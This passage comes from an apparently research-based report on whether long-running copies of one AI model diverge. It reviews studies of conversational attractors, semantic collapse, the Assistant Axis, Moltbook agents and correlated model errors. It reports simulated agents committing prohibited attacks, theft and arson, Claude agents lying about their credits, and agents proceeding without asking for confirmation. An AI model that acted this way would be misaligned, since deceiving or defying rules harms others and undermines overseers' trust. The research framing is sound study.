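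When the researchers let the copies end the conversation, the copies usually did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had not reached the spiritual stage. The full pattern therefore appeared mainly in conversations the copies could not leave. All the copies also started without any history, so the test doesn't show whether an agent with months of its own notes would end up there too.

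### How a small bias can grow

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) explains the pattern as a small bias that builds on itself. The post compares it to asking an image generator to reproduce a picture, then reproduce the result, hundreds of times. A tendency too weak to notice in one image, such as a slight preference for adding racial diversity, eventually turns everyone in the picture into a caricature. On this account, training Claude to be friendly, open-minded and curious made it slightly inclined toward spiritual talk. This doesn't show in an answer about flatworm genetics, but when two copies of Claude talk, each answers the other's slightly spiritual message with a slightly more spiritual one.

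A toy calculation shows why the same bias can be invisible in one setting and dominant in another. Let $x_t$ measure how strongly message $t$ leans toward spiritual themes. Suppose each message keeps a share $r$ of the previous message's lean and adds a small bias $b$:

$$x_{t+1} = r\,x_t + b$$

The lean then settles at $b/(1-r)$. When a person keeps bringing up new subjects, little of the lean carries over from turn to turn, and with $r = 0.5$ it never exceeds $2b$. Nearly all of it carries over when two copies hear only each other. With $r = 0.98$, the lean reaches about $23b$ after 30 turns and eventually approaches $50b$. As in the earlier models of chance, the lean is pulled toward a fixed level, but here that level depends on how closed the conversation is.

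Astral Codex Ten offers the explanation as a theory, and nobody has measured $r$ or $b$ in these conversations. Results from later models suggest that the bias, whatever it is, depends on details of training. In April 2026, Anthropic reported results for several generations of Claude in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns with another copy of itself, and each conversation began with an instruction to act freely.

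| Model | Reported ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to end the conversation | 55% |

The bliss ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation on. Consciousness was the main topic in 72 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5 percent of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centered on uncertainty, often about its own experience. Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 emojis per conversation, while Opus 4.5 used 0.2.

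An operator who upgrades the model behind a long-running agent may also change where the agent tends to drift. These tendencies are strong but far from universal. If 55 percent of conversations end in one way, two independent conversations will both end that way only about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic also leaves open whether these patterns should be called personalities or just trained habits of style. Some conversations opened with a small task the copies had invented, but this structure faded within a few turns.

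### Debates that end in a model's own manner

Copies with no task are an extreme case. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of agents debate each of 20 controversial social or policy questions for 20 turns. One agent argued in favor and the other against, and each received prepared arguments for its side. The two agents ran on the same model in *self-play* and on different models in *mixed play*.

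To follow a debate, the researchers converted each response into a vector of 384 numbers and subtracted the average vector for that question. The resulting vector reflected how an agent argued more than what the question was. In self-play, every model's debates began in the same region and then moved apart, each toward a region typical of its model.

Ko and Geiping measured how separate these final regions were with a *basin separation score*:

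$$S(A) = \frac{\min_{B \neq A} D(A,B)}{W(A)}$$

Here $W(A)$ is the spread of model A's final responses, measured as their average squared distance from their center. $D(A,B)$ is the average squared distance between a final response by A and one by B, where B is whichever other model is closest to A. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping read any score above one as a sign that a model's final responses are separate from those of the closest other model.

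But a score can't fall below one. The distance between the two sets always includes the spread of both. If $g$ is the distance between their centers, then

$$D(A,B) = W(A) + W(B) + g^2$$

$$S(A) = 1 + \frac{W(B) + g^2}{W(A)}$$

The score is weak evidence of whether the models' endings were separate. Two models with the same center and spread would each score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. Their endings may still have been separate, because in 384 dimensions two groups can be distinct even if their centers are close compared with their spread. A high score isn't proof of separation either, because it can come from a neighbor whose endings are widely scattered.

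Two further checks are more convincing. When both agents were neutral discussants with no side to defend, the conversations still moved to different regions for different models, so the roles had not created the pattern. The researchers also repeated some of the debates with three random seeds, and the repetitions ended in comparable regions. This is the study's most useful result for the question of diverging copies, because the repeated debates differed only by chance, and over 20 turns, at least, those differences did not build up into a distinct manner of arguing.

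The regions correspond to behavior a reader could recognize. Another model rated each turn on several traits from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku scored 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5. Nemotron scored 0.84 for agreeing readily, compared with 0.12 for Grok.

Agents also changed when they debated a different model. Ko and Geiping's measure of *pull* is 0 if an agent ends where it would against a copy of itself and 1 if it moves all the way to its partner's usual ending. It counts only movement along the line between those two endpoints. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest average pull, at 0.67, and Claude Haiku the lowest, at 0.27. In debates between Nemotron and Haiku, Nemotron's pull was 0.54 higher than Haiku's. Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Haiku does.

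These pull scores are probably too high, because random variation can look like influence. Suppose a model's endings vary from run to run and its partner has no effect on it. If its self-play ending was unusual, its next ending will probably be closer to the model's average, and usually closer to the partner's ending too. A model with more variable endings would then seem easier to influence. The change in Haiku's partners is better evidence, because it concerns a specific trait that Haiku already had.

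So an agent's behavior depends on the agents it works with as well as on its weights. A copy that works with Claude Haiku for months may pick up habits that a copy working only with other copies of itself does not. Whether those habits would last after the partner left is unknown, since the debates stopped at 20 turns and the agents kept no memory between debates.

### A thousand rounds with memory

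*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested conditions closer to those of a long-running agent. Three copies of a model talked for up to 1,000 rounds, speaking in random order each round, with no task, roles or reward. Each copy saw the recent dialogue and had a long-term memory from which the harness retrieved records of earlier interactions. The researchers ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, three times each at this length.

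The researchers use *semantic collapse* to mean that the agents cover an ever narrower range of meaning within a run, and that independent runs differ little from one another. They combined the text of every ten rounds into one vector and measured the distances between vectors, where 0 means that two vectors point the same way. The last 500 rounds were on average only 0.19 from the first ten. Equal amounts of text also covered a slightly narrower range of meaning late in the runs than early on. The agents kept using new words, though, so someone who only counted vocabulary would have thought the conversation was still developing.

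To compare models with people, Kong and colleagues took six open Reddit discussions and had four models continue conversations on the same topics, up to the same length. The human threads moved farther from their starting points, by 0.14 on the same scale, and covered a much wider range at any one time. Six threads are a small sample, and a Reddit thread draws on many people with different lives, while the models had no new information.

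The researchers then tried thirteen kinds of intervention to restore diversity to the conversations, but none worked reliably. They changed the temperature, the prompts, the memory and the number of agents. They gave agents personas based on the biographies of well-known scholars, mixed different models in one group, used versions with fewer safety restrictions, and injected random disturbances every 30 rounds. In one model, they reduced a measured tendency to go along with others by 58 percent. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 gave Phi-4 a vocabulary 36 times as large, but the distance from its starting point fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training a model for diversity increased the distance between runs, but only because each run ended up repeating different nonsense.

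Most conditions had only three runs per model, and the researchers applied a strict correction for the large number of tests, so a moderate improvement could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result was consistent across many methods. A single agent that read only its own earlier output showed the same narrowing, so the effect doesn't require a second agent.

### Narrowing toward a default or toward one's own past

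An agent that keeps repeating itself may be stuck in habits it happened to form early, rather than having returned to the model's defaults. In that case, two copies would both become repetitive but settle into different habits, which would still be a kind of individuality.

The distance between independent runs helps to distinguish the two. Kong and colleagues describe it as low throughout, which suggests a common destination. Yet some of their own figures point the other way. These are averages over runs of 200 rounds at temperature zero:

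| Model | Distance from the run's own beginning | Distance between independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4-mini | 0.11 | 0.27 |

Each run stayed near its own beginning and was two and a half to three times as far from the other runs of the same model as from that beginning. This looks more like each run locking in early than like all of them returning to one default. The evidence is limited because each model had only three runs, at an unusual setting, and the vectors reflect subject matter at least as much as character.

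The mechanism that Kong and colleagues propose would also favor lock-in. They replayed transcripts through the small model Llama 3 8B and examined its *attention heads*, the components that determine which earlier text influences the next word. Some heads find an earlier occurrence of the current phrase and predict the same continuation. These heads retrieved old continuations somewhat more strongly as the conversation went on. In 61 percent of 759 such cases, the earlier continuation was the model's top prediction. A model that copies earlier text in the conversation will tend to repeat itself, much like the agents that Wan and colleagues found imitating their previous responses.

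Memory seems to contribute to the differences between runs. When the researchers removed long-term memory from GPT-4-mini agents, the runs stayed closer to their starting points and to one another. This result fits the idea that each copy's records help keep it distinct, although this test too covered one model and three runs.

The models remained recognizable from their writing. A classifier trained on other runs estimated which of the five models had written a passage. Averaged over the 1,000 rounds, it assigned the correct model a probability between 0.72 and 0.99, compared with 0.20 for guessing. Separate runs of the same model may therefore still settle into different patterns, but within the range that the model's character allows.

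### The Assistant Axis

All of these measurements use finished text. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character inside the model. While a model reads and writes, it computes long lists of numbers, its *activations*. The researchers told three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and leviathan. They recorded the average activations for each role and for the model's ordinary behavior as an AI assistant. The *Assistant Axis* is the difference between the ordinary activations and the average over the roles:

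$$v = \bar h_{\text{assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

The farther a response's activations lie in this direction, the more the model is acting as its usual assistant. The researchers confirmed that the direction affects behavior by artificially pushing activations the opposite way, which made the models claim more often to be somebody else. For example, Qwen, told to act as an economist, said it was born in São Paulo.

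The researchers then followed the models through conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing tasks. All three moved away from it when users were emotionally vulnerable, discussed the nature of AI, or demanded that the model describe its inner experience.

This may explain the bliss state. When the researchers pushed Llama and Gemma very far from the assistant end, both began to write in a mystical, poetic style. Two copies of Claude discussing their own consciousness are having the kind of conversation that moves other models in that direction. If Claude works similarly, the bliss state was a drift away from its everyday assistant character. A model in a closed loop can then end up behaving quite differently from how it did at the start of the conversation, even though its weights are the same. Lu and colleagues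 did not study Claude, so this connection is a hypothesis.

Movement along the axis isn't evidence that copies have become different from each other either. If two copies counsel distressed users for a month, both may leave the assistant region, but probably in the same direction. Two coding agents should both stay inside the region, even if their notes on testing are very different.

The drift may also be short-lived. The content of the latest user message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in a response's position, and Lu and colleagues conclude that this message matters more than the model's previous position. An agent that has had a long philosophical conversation might therefore return to normal as soon as someone asks it to fix a bug. However, their calculation did not include the previous position as a predictor, and the agents had no persistent memory. An agent that saved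 its philosophical conclusions in its notes would reread them before fixing the bug, so its drift might last longer.

An operator who wants copies to keep the default character can hold them there directly. Lu and colleagues' method, *activation capping*, leaves the activations $h$ alone unless they fall below a threshold $\tau$ on the axis, and then raises them to the threshold:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

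Here $v$ has length one, and $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position on the axis. In tests on Qwen and Llama with prompts that used a persona to elicit harmful answers, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent without lowering performance on four standard benchmarks. Capping would not make copies identical, because it restricts only one direction. Two agents could be equally assistant-like and still differ in methods, knowledge and much of their manner.

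### Agents that have owners

Real agents rarely talk only to themselves, since users bring them problems and the world around them changes. Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment, is a good place to study the effect of such input because each agent has a human owner who sets it up and can keep adjusting it. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) draws on 13.5 million posts and comments collected from Moltbook between January and June 2026, and focuses on 30,076 agents that posted regularly.

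For each week, the study measured how varied an agent's own posts were and how far those posts were from the most similar posts by other agents. Two unrelated Reddit posts are typically about 0.89 apart.

| Measure | Moltbook agents | Reddit users | Agents' change per week, first four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of an author's own posts | 0.49 | 0.79 | −0.0130 |
| Distance from the most similar posts by others | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.0024 |

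The agents' posts became less varied with age, and the Reddit users' posts did not. Again, this narrowing was much clearer than any convergence on a common default. The agents became more alike so slowly that they would take about ten months to lose a third of their distance from one another, if the decline continued at all. When the researchers compared older and younger agents in the same week, the change in this distance was too small to distinguish from zero. Among agents observed for at least four weeks, 65 percent lost some variety in their own posts, but only 45 percent moved closer to other agents.

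Agents' places in the ranking were also fairly stable from week to week, with a correlation of about 0.7. Lai and colleagues note that an earlier study of Moltbook similarly found that agents kept their individual differences and the population did not settle into shared norms. Other early studies described stereotyped content and weaker reciprocity than on human platforms. These findings are compatible, because an agent can keep its own habits and still write clichés.

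Some agents resisted the narrowing. About 12.7 percent ranked in the top fifth on both measures, and most of those with enough data showed no significant decline in rank. These ranks only compare agents with each other, so they don't show that one agent in eight was original by human standards. In the group observed for eight weeks, every agent was less varied in every week than a Reddit user is in a typical week.

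The researchers interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53 to find out what the owners of the more novel agents did. One warned that "a narrow seed gives you a monoculture". Another avoided giving his agent a narrow task and discussed books and culture with it at length, which he described as giving it a library card. A third had set his agent to write about food affordability, then widened its subject to finance when its replies became repetitive.

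In the survey, owners of agents with more varied posts were more likely to judge their agent by its originality (69 percent, compared with 39 percent of other owners). They did not make changes to their agents significantly more often, but they changed different things. Of those who had made changes, 39 percent had most recently changed the agent's model settings, tools or information sources, compared with 6 percent in the less varied group. Owners in the less varied group had more often changed their agent's stored context or memory (47 percent, compared with 18 percent). Perhaps outside material widens the range of subjects an agent writes about, while more notes on its past keep it on the same ones. Or owners may edit an agent's memory because the agent has already become repetitive.

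This supports the idea that people can keep agents from narrowing but doesn't prove it. The researchers chose most of the agents for their novelty and didn't randomly assign owners to different practices. The agents ran on different models that could change over time, and owners may have written some of the posts themselves. For the same reasons, a stable rank on Moltbook isn't evidence that copies of one model stay different. It could reflect a different model or different instructions.

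This result does not necessarily conflict with the failure of random disturbances in the study by Kong and colleagues, which shares two researchers with this one. An agent can easily drop a disturbance that appears once and has no connection to the conversation. An owner's interests keep coming back in new forms, and the owner notices when the agent repeats itself.

### When defaults should win and when history should

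The toy calculation can include this kind of continuing influence. Let $h$ stand for what an agent's own situation adds at each step, through its users, its work or its notes:

$$x_{t+1} = r\,x_t + b + h$$

Two copies have the same $b$ but may have different values of $h$. A difference $d$ that comes from a single event shrinks to $r^t d$ after $t$ steps. With $r = 0.98$, half of it is gone after 34 steps and 98 percent after 200. If the influences continue, the difference between the copies instead settles at

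$$\frac{h_A - h_B}{1-r}$$

A strong carry-over from one step to the next therefore amplifies a lasting difference between two copies just as it amplifies their shared bias.

An agent should drift back to the model's defaults when it receives little new input and its notes contain nothing distinctive. This is likely for an idle agent that mostly rereads and summarizes its own output. Copies that talk mainly to each other should also drift back. Each copy reads the other's peculiarities as often as its own, so these tend to average out, while both copies keep adding the same bias. The OpenLife agents fit this prediction, even though they ran on several models: they wrote distinctively when working alone but not in their group chat.

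The copies' separate histories should outweigh the model's defaults when the copies continue to have different users, tasks or sources, as on Moltbook. This can also happen without outside input if the harness loads a distinctive note at the start of every session. A single remark about not asking for confirmation would soon lose its influence in a long conversation, but a note that says the same thing influences the agent again each session. With such a note, running without outside input might even strengthen the difference. Separate work alone may not be enough, since two copies that write ordinary code for different companies receive similar input.

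These predictions don't account for agents copying their own past, which could preserve early accidents for much longer than the formula allows. A direct test would start with copies that have built up separate memories over several months. Researchers would save each agent's state, let one set of copies continue its usual work and have another set talk only among themselves, then compare both with fresh copies in the same conversations. If the experienced agents in the closed group ended up behaving like the fresh copies, the model's defaults would have outweighed their separate memories. If they settled just as quickly but into patterns of their own, their histories would have determined those patterns.

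## How the differences compare with those between distinct models

The size of any difference between copies with separate memories means little without a comparison. The differences between distinct models provide a natural one, because few people would call Claude and Gemini the same agent. If two copies of Claude came to differ as much as Claude and Gemini do, it would be hard to still describe them as one model with different notes.

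### Splitting the variation

Suppose an experimenter gives many agents the same task several times and scores each attempt for caution. The score of agent $a$, running on model $m$, in attempt $r$ is

$$y_{mar} = \mu + M_m + H_{ma} + \varepsilon_{mar}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and $M_m$ is how far agents on this model are from it on average. $H_{ma}$ is how far this agent's own average is from that of its model. For copies that started out identical, this gap comes from their separate histories. The last term is chance variation from one attempt to the next. If the parts are independent, their variances add up:

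$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma_M^2 + \sigma_H^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

In an invented example, five copies of each of four models have worked separately for a month. The experimenter tests a saved version of each copy 25 times, scoring caution from 0 to 100, and then works upward from the smallest unit:

1. One copy's scores have a variance of 100 around their average. This is chance.
2. The averages of copies on the same model have a variance of 13. Averaging 25 attempts still leaves $100/25 = 4$ from chance, so history accounts for the other 9.
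3. The averages of the four models have a variance of 38.6. Averaging five copies leaves $13/5 = 2.6$ from history and chance, so the model accounts for 36.

| Source | Variance | Share of all variation | Share without chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 36 | 25% | 80% |
| History | 9 | 6% | 20% |
| Chance | 100 | 69% | |

The typical gap between two copies of one model is then $\sqrt{2 \times 9} \approx 4.2$ points, a little less than half the typical gap of $\sqrt{2 \times 45} \approx 9.5$ points between agents on different models.

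An experimenter who tested each copy only once would find a variance of 109 among copies and might mistake all of it for individuality. *Sustained Heterogeneity* contains a real example, in which apparent driving styles did not carry over from one run to the next.

The share of variation each factor explains also depends on what the experimenter varies. In *Stable Personas* (2026), persona prompts accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in how strongly agents expressed a persona, and the choice of model for less than 3 percent. The prompts told agents to behave in very different ways, so the small share for models doesn't mean the models were nearly identical. In *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026), the story in which a task was set explained 5 to 31 times as much variation in information-gathering actions as the persona did. A fair test of copies therefore needs histories that differ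 about as much as those of real agents, and tasks on which both models and copies could plausibly differ.

### Groups of copies and mixed groups

In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) compared groups of copies of the same model with groups of different models. The agents planned a fictional project in a group chat, usually a food delivery app with a budget of €50,000. Each agent's instructions contained only its nickname and a list of the other agents. The study covered 208 runs and 13,786 messages under twelve conditions.

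Two language models independently marked each message for five traits, such as taking the lead, agreeing or giving technical detail. An agent's profile was the share of its messages that had each trait. El Kandoussi compared profiles by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two profiles have the same proportions and 0 when they have no trait in common.

| Group | Average similarity between agents |
|---|---|
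| Different models, neutral names | 0.56 |
| Different models, real model names | 0.77 |
| Eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B, neutral names | 0.85 |
| Different models, empty prompt | 0.89 |

With neutral names, different models behaved much less alike than copies did. The copies' score of 0.85 may not reflect real differences between them, because each agent wrote only about eleven messages per run and its profile depended heavily on chance. If each of five independent traits appeared in 30 percent of messages, two identical agents would still score a little over 0.8 on average.

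However, two models could seem almost the same or very different depending on the situation. When agents saw names like "GPT-OSS 120B" instead of "Agent-A", all of them gave more technical detail, and they took the lead and agreed less often. With an empty prompt, different models were slightly more alike than the Llama copies had been with their short prompt. When each agent worked alone, only 4.2 percent of messages showed any of the traits, compared with 64.3 percent in the mixed groups. The gap between two copies may also depend on the situation.

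Unlike the Llama groups, the mixed groups also included a retired model that could only return an error notice, and some agents responded by taking over its work. El Kandoussi left direct reactions to the failure out of the profiles, but it could still have affected who took the lead. All the groups of copies used the same model, so copies of another model might be less alike. The conversations were also short and the agents had no long-term memory, so the 0.85 figure doesn't apply to copies after months of separate work.

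### Five towns with the same starting conditions

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, followed agents with persistent memories for much longer. They ran five simulated towns for fifteen days, each with ten agents and the same places, tools, resources and laws. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Agents kept a record of events, a diary and notes on their relationships. They could vote on new laws. They could also attack one another, steal and set buildings on fire, although the rules prohibited this. Agents died if they ran out of energy.

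| Model | Survivors in its own town | Prohibited actions in its own town | Prohibited actions in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0.0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98 percent of them in favor, and added 32 articles to their constitution. The Grok agents attacked one another and burned buildings, and all died within four days. The Gemini agents committed crimes throughout, but all survived. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes, never voted, and died out. Three agents survived in the mixed town.

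Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and report that the numbers varied but each town kept its broad character. At the level of a whole town, the model seems to have mattered more than chance differences between runs. But they published only one representative run per town and no figures for how much the runs varied, so nobody can calculate how much of the variation came from each.

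Individual agents can be compared in the mixed town because several shared a model. Three ran on Gemini, and prohibited actions made up 7.8, 3.1 and 0.6 percent of what they did. The first two committed 216 of the town's 237 crimes. When the split above is applied to the rates of all ten agents, the model accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. The rest combines the effects of history, chance and the agents' assigned roles, such as scientist or conflict mediator. This estimate is very rough because it rests on just ten agents, one of them extreme, but it shows that agents on the same model can differ widely even though a model can clearly shape a whole town.

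The roles were the same in every town, so they can't explain why the towns turned out differently, but they could have made copies within a town differ from the start.

The agents' behavior also varied with their companions. Grok's rate of prohibited actions was about a tenth as high in the mixed town as in its own. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town but told the most verified lies, typically claiming to have no credits left when records showed they still had some. In the mixed town, none of the twelve verified lies came from a Claude agent. A model's behavior in one group may therefore be a poor guide to its behavior in another.

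Akkil and colleagues work for Emergence AI, the company that built the platform, so they have an interest in showing that such long simulations reveal what shorter tests miss. They also used cheaper models and don't claim to rank the companies' best ones.

### Six traits of working agents

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, looked for the model's influence in records of ordinary agent work. They collected 345,667 records from public benchmarks and analyzed a sample of 27,803, covering 80 models, 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses. The analysis had four stages:

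1. A language model labeled the actions in each step, such as planning or checking a result, and a program counted kinds of words. This gave 318 features, such as how often a step with planning follows one in which the agent checked a result, or how often the agent writes "we".
2. The researchers estimated the average effect of each task and harness on each feature and subtracted it.
3. They kept a feature only if a model's average was reliable within a task, models differed in similar ways across tasks, and the model accounted for at least 10 percent of the remaining variation. Of the 318 features, 79 passed.
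4. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that explain why features rise and fall together.

They found two factors in the agents' actions (the first two in the table) and four in their language:

| Factor | What an agent with a high score does | Models with high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 |
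| Deliberate | Analyzes what it has just seen before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3 models |
| Responsible | Writes as if working with the reader ("we", "please") | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o |
| Energetic | Describes its own checking in a positive tone | DeepSeek V3.2-Exp, MiniMax M2.1 |
| Absolutist | Often uses words like "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 |

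The two action factors explain 78 percent of the variation between the models' averages on the action features that passed, and the four language factors explain 71 percent on the language features that passed. These percentages don't measure how much of an individual agent's behavior is determined by its model.

The better figure for single runs is the *intraclass correlation*, the model's share of the variation left after the adjustment for task and harness:

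$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The share of variation that was between models ranged from 0.10 to 0.49 across the 79 features, and was highest for the use of "we". Even for these features, which were chosen because they distinguish models, more than half of the variation was between runs of the same model. The variation between runs includes chance and differences between assignments. It probably includes little accumulated history, because benchmark runs normally start afresh.

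A model can still have a recognizable character when single runs vary this much. If $\rho = 0.2$, the model accounts for a fifth of the variation in single runs. For averages over $k$ runs, its share is

$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

which reaches 96 percent at $k = 100$. The effect of a copy's history could likewise be too small to notice in one run but clear in the average of a hundred.

Distinct models can come from the same company. On a scale where one unit is the standard deviation across models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.19 for "planful" and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, scored 1.98. For "energetic", the score fell from 1.18 to −0.79. Upgrading an agent's model may therefore change how it works as much as switching to a competitor's model.

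The factors hardly matched the models' self-descriptions. The Energetic factor had a correlation of only 0.07 with self-reported extraversion, the closest trait on a standard personality questionnaire. Experimenters should therefore compare copies by observing their work as well as by asking them to describe themselves.

The action factors depend on labels assigned by a language model, and those labels are uncertain. When a person labeled 56 of the same steps, agreement with the model was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language factors don't use these labels. Both action factors still reappeared when Zhao and colleagues left out any one kind of task, while the absolutist factor was the least stable of the six.

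The model profiles describe agents early in their histories. When models were swapped and the new model inherited the session record, some of its habits shifted most of the way toward another model's. A long-running agent may therefore no longer fit its model's profile.

### How alike distinct models are

Two copies could come to differ as much as two models simply because the models hardly differ. In Parikh's census of one-word answers, different models often gave the same answer. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 percent of all answers from 105 models. When asked for a tree, the models said oak 95 percent of the time. When asked for any word, they said "serendipity" 46 percent of the time.

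Models that did not give the most common answer mostly gave the same second choice. For example, 91 percent of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable data. The models' most common answer averaged 69 percent of responses, compared with 36 percent for people's most common first response. This comparison is approximate because the people were American students from around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could.

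How distinct two models appear depends partly on the question. The models named the Sahara 99 percent of the time when asked for a desert, but honesty, their most common answer when asked for a virtue, came up only 23 percent of the time. Almost any agents, copies or not, will look alike if they are asked to name a desert.

Different models also make similar mistakes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had 15 open models estimate 529 quantities, many of them very large or very small. They measured each error in powers of ten, so that an estimate of 1,000 for a true value of 100 has an error of 1. Across questions, the errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.906 when the answers came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models.

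If the models' errors have similar variances, these correlations give a version of the split. About 59 percent of the variation in error is common to different models, another 32 percent ($0.906 - 0.591$) is specific to each model, and 9 percent is chance. History has no share because the agents had no memories.

All the models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but this explained only about a sixth of the error that a model repeated on each question. They may have learned the same wrong facts from similar training texts. Errors in the answer key could also make models look wrong together, but removing the 5.5 percent of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average error on each question by only about 5 percent. The models were fairly small, with 3 to 72 billion weights.

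Larger models show a similar pattern in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper cites as typical between human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

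Two agents may agree on a wrong answer only because that answer is tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that could help distinguish copies of one model from distinct models. The measure pairs repeated answers from two agents, keeps the pairs in which at least one answer is wrong, and calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer. It then compares that share with a baseline calculated from other models' mistakes on the same questions. Applied to two long-running copies, it would show whether their memories had led them to make different mistakes or whether they still made the same mistakes more often than distinct models do.

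### The comparison still missing

No study has yet tested both distinct models and long-lived copies of one agent with separate memories on the same tasks. The studies of distinct models mostly used agents without long histories. *Emergence World* gave its agents memories, but it also gave them different roles and didn't test them afterwards on common tasks.

*The Memory Trap* hints that history could sometimes matter more than the model. When given one note from a coding task, Sonnet 4.6 went ahead without asking far more often than any of the five Claude models did with no notes. But Fable 5 stayed cautious when given its own notes, so the effect of a history can depend on the model. Kang and colleagues likewise found that the same persona and memories changed how closely one model followed rules but hardly affected two others.

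The simple equation above can't separate such combined effects from history. To do that, an experimenter would have to give every model the same set of histories:

1. Start ten copies of each of several models with the same instructions and no notes.
2. Prepare ten working lives, each with its own simulated users, files and problems, and assign one copy of every model to each.
3. Repeat some combinations of model and working life, to see how far copies diverge through chance alone.
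4. After several months, test saved versions of all the agents many times on the same new tasks, with and without their memories.

If separate histories make individuals, agents on the same model should differ about as much as agents on different models, even in unrelated work. If copies remain one model with different notes, they should differ much less on subjects their notes don't cover. An experimenter could test the third view by adding a group of agents whose weights also train on their own experience. Those agents should keep their differences when the experimenter removes their notes.

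Alisch and colleagues have come closest to making this comparison so far. They measured the effects of memory, persona and model on the same 105 measures and found that all three changed how agents behaved. But the agents in their memory transplants had different personas from the start. They also ran the same fifty personas in ten worlds with Qwen and ten with Llama 4 Scout. If they saved and tested the agents from all twenty worlds, they could compare the distance between ten Qwen versions of one persona with the distance between its Qwen and Llama versions. This would give a first estimate of how the effect of history compares with that of the model, although the Qwen runs lasted only about three days each.

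## Whether differences between copies improve their joint work

An operator may care only that many copies achieve more than one copy would, whether or not they have become individuals. *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper by Tom Davidson and a co-author, considers how fast technology might advance once AI systems can do AI research. In a forum discussion of the paper, a critic objected that human researchers bring their own ideas, training and backgrounds, while parallel AI systems are identical clones. One author replied by imagining that a laboratory could duplicate Ava, a talented engineer. The copies would bring no new background, but they could work on separate tasks, retrain and come up with new ideas. Other people the laboratory could hire would probably be less able than Ava. The critic accepted that the first few Avas would add about as much as the original, but thought that a large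 company of Avas would share all of her blind spots.

Duplicated work is a bigger problem in research than in manufacturing, as the economist Phil Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A second identical factory doubles output, but a second team that discovers the same algorithm adds almost nothing, because everyone can use the first team's. Adding researchers speeds up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Trammell thinks today's AI instances are much less diverse than a human team of the same size, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But Trammell expects that further training could eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

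### Different searches and different mistakes

Copies can help each other by searching in different places. They can also help by making different mistakes, since one can then correct another's.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each of two copies finds 20. Together they find 20 if they find the same ones, 36 on average if their finds are unrelated, and 40 if they divide the program so that their finds don't overlap. Now suppose three copies vote on whether a reported flaw is real, and each is wrong 20 percent of the time. The majority is wrong about 10 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but 20 percent of the time, no better than a single copy, if they always make the same errors.

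One kind of difference doesn't guarantee the other. Two copies can search different files and both overlook the same type of flaw.

For numerical estimates, a standard formula shows how much shared error reduces the value of a group. If the errors of any two agents have correlation $\rho$, then averaging $n$ agents is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

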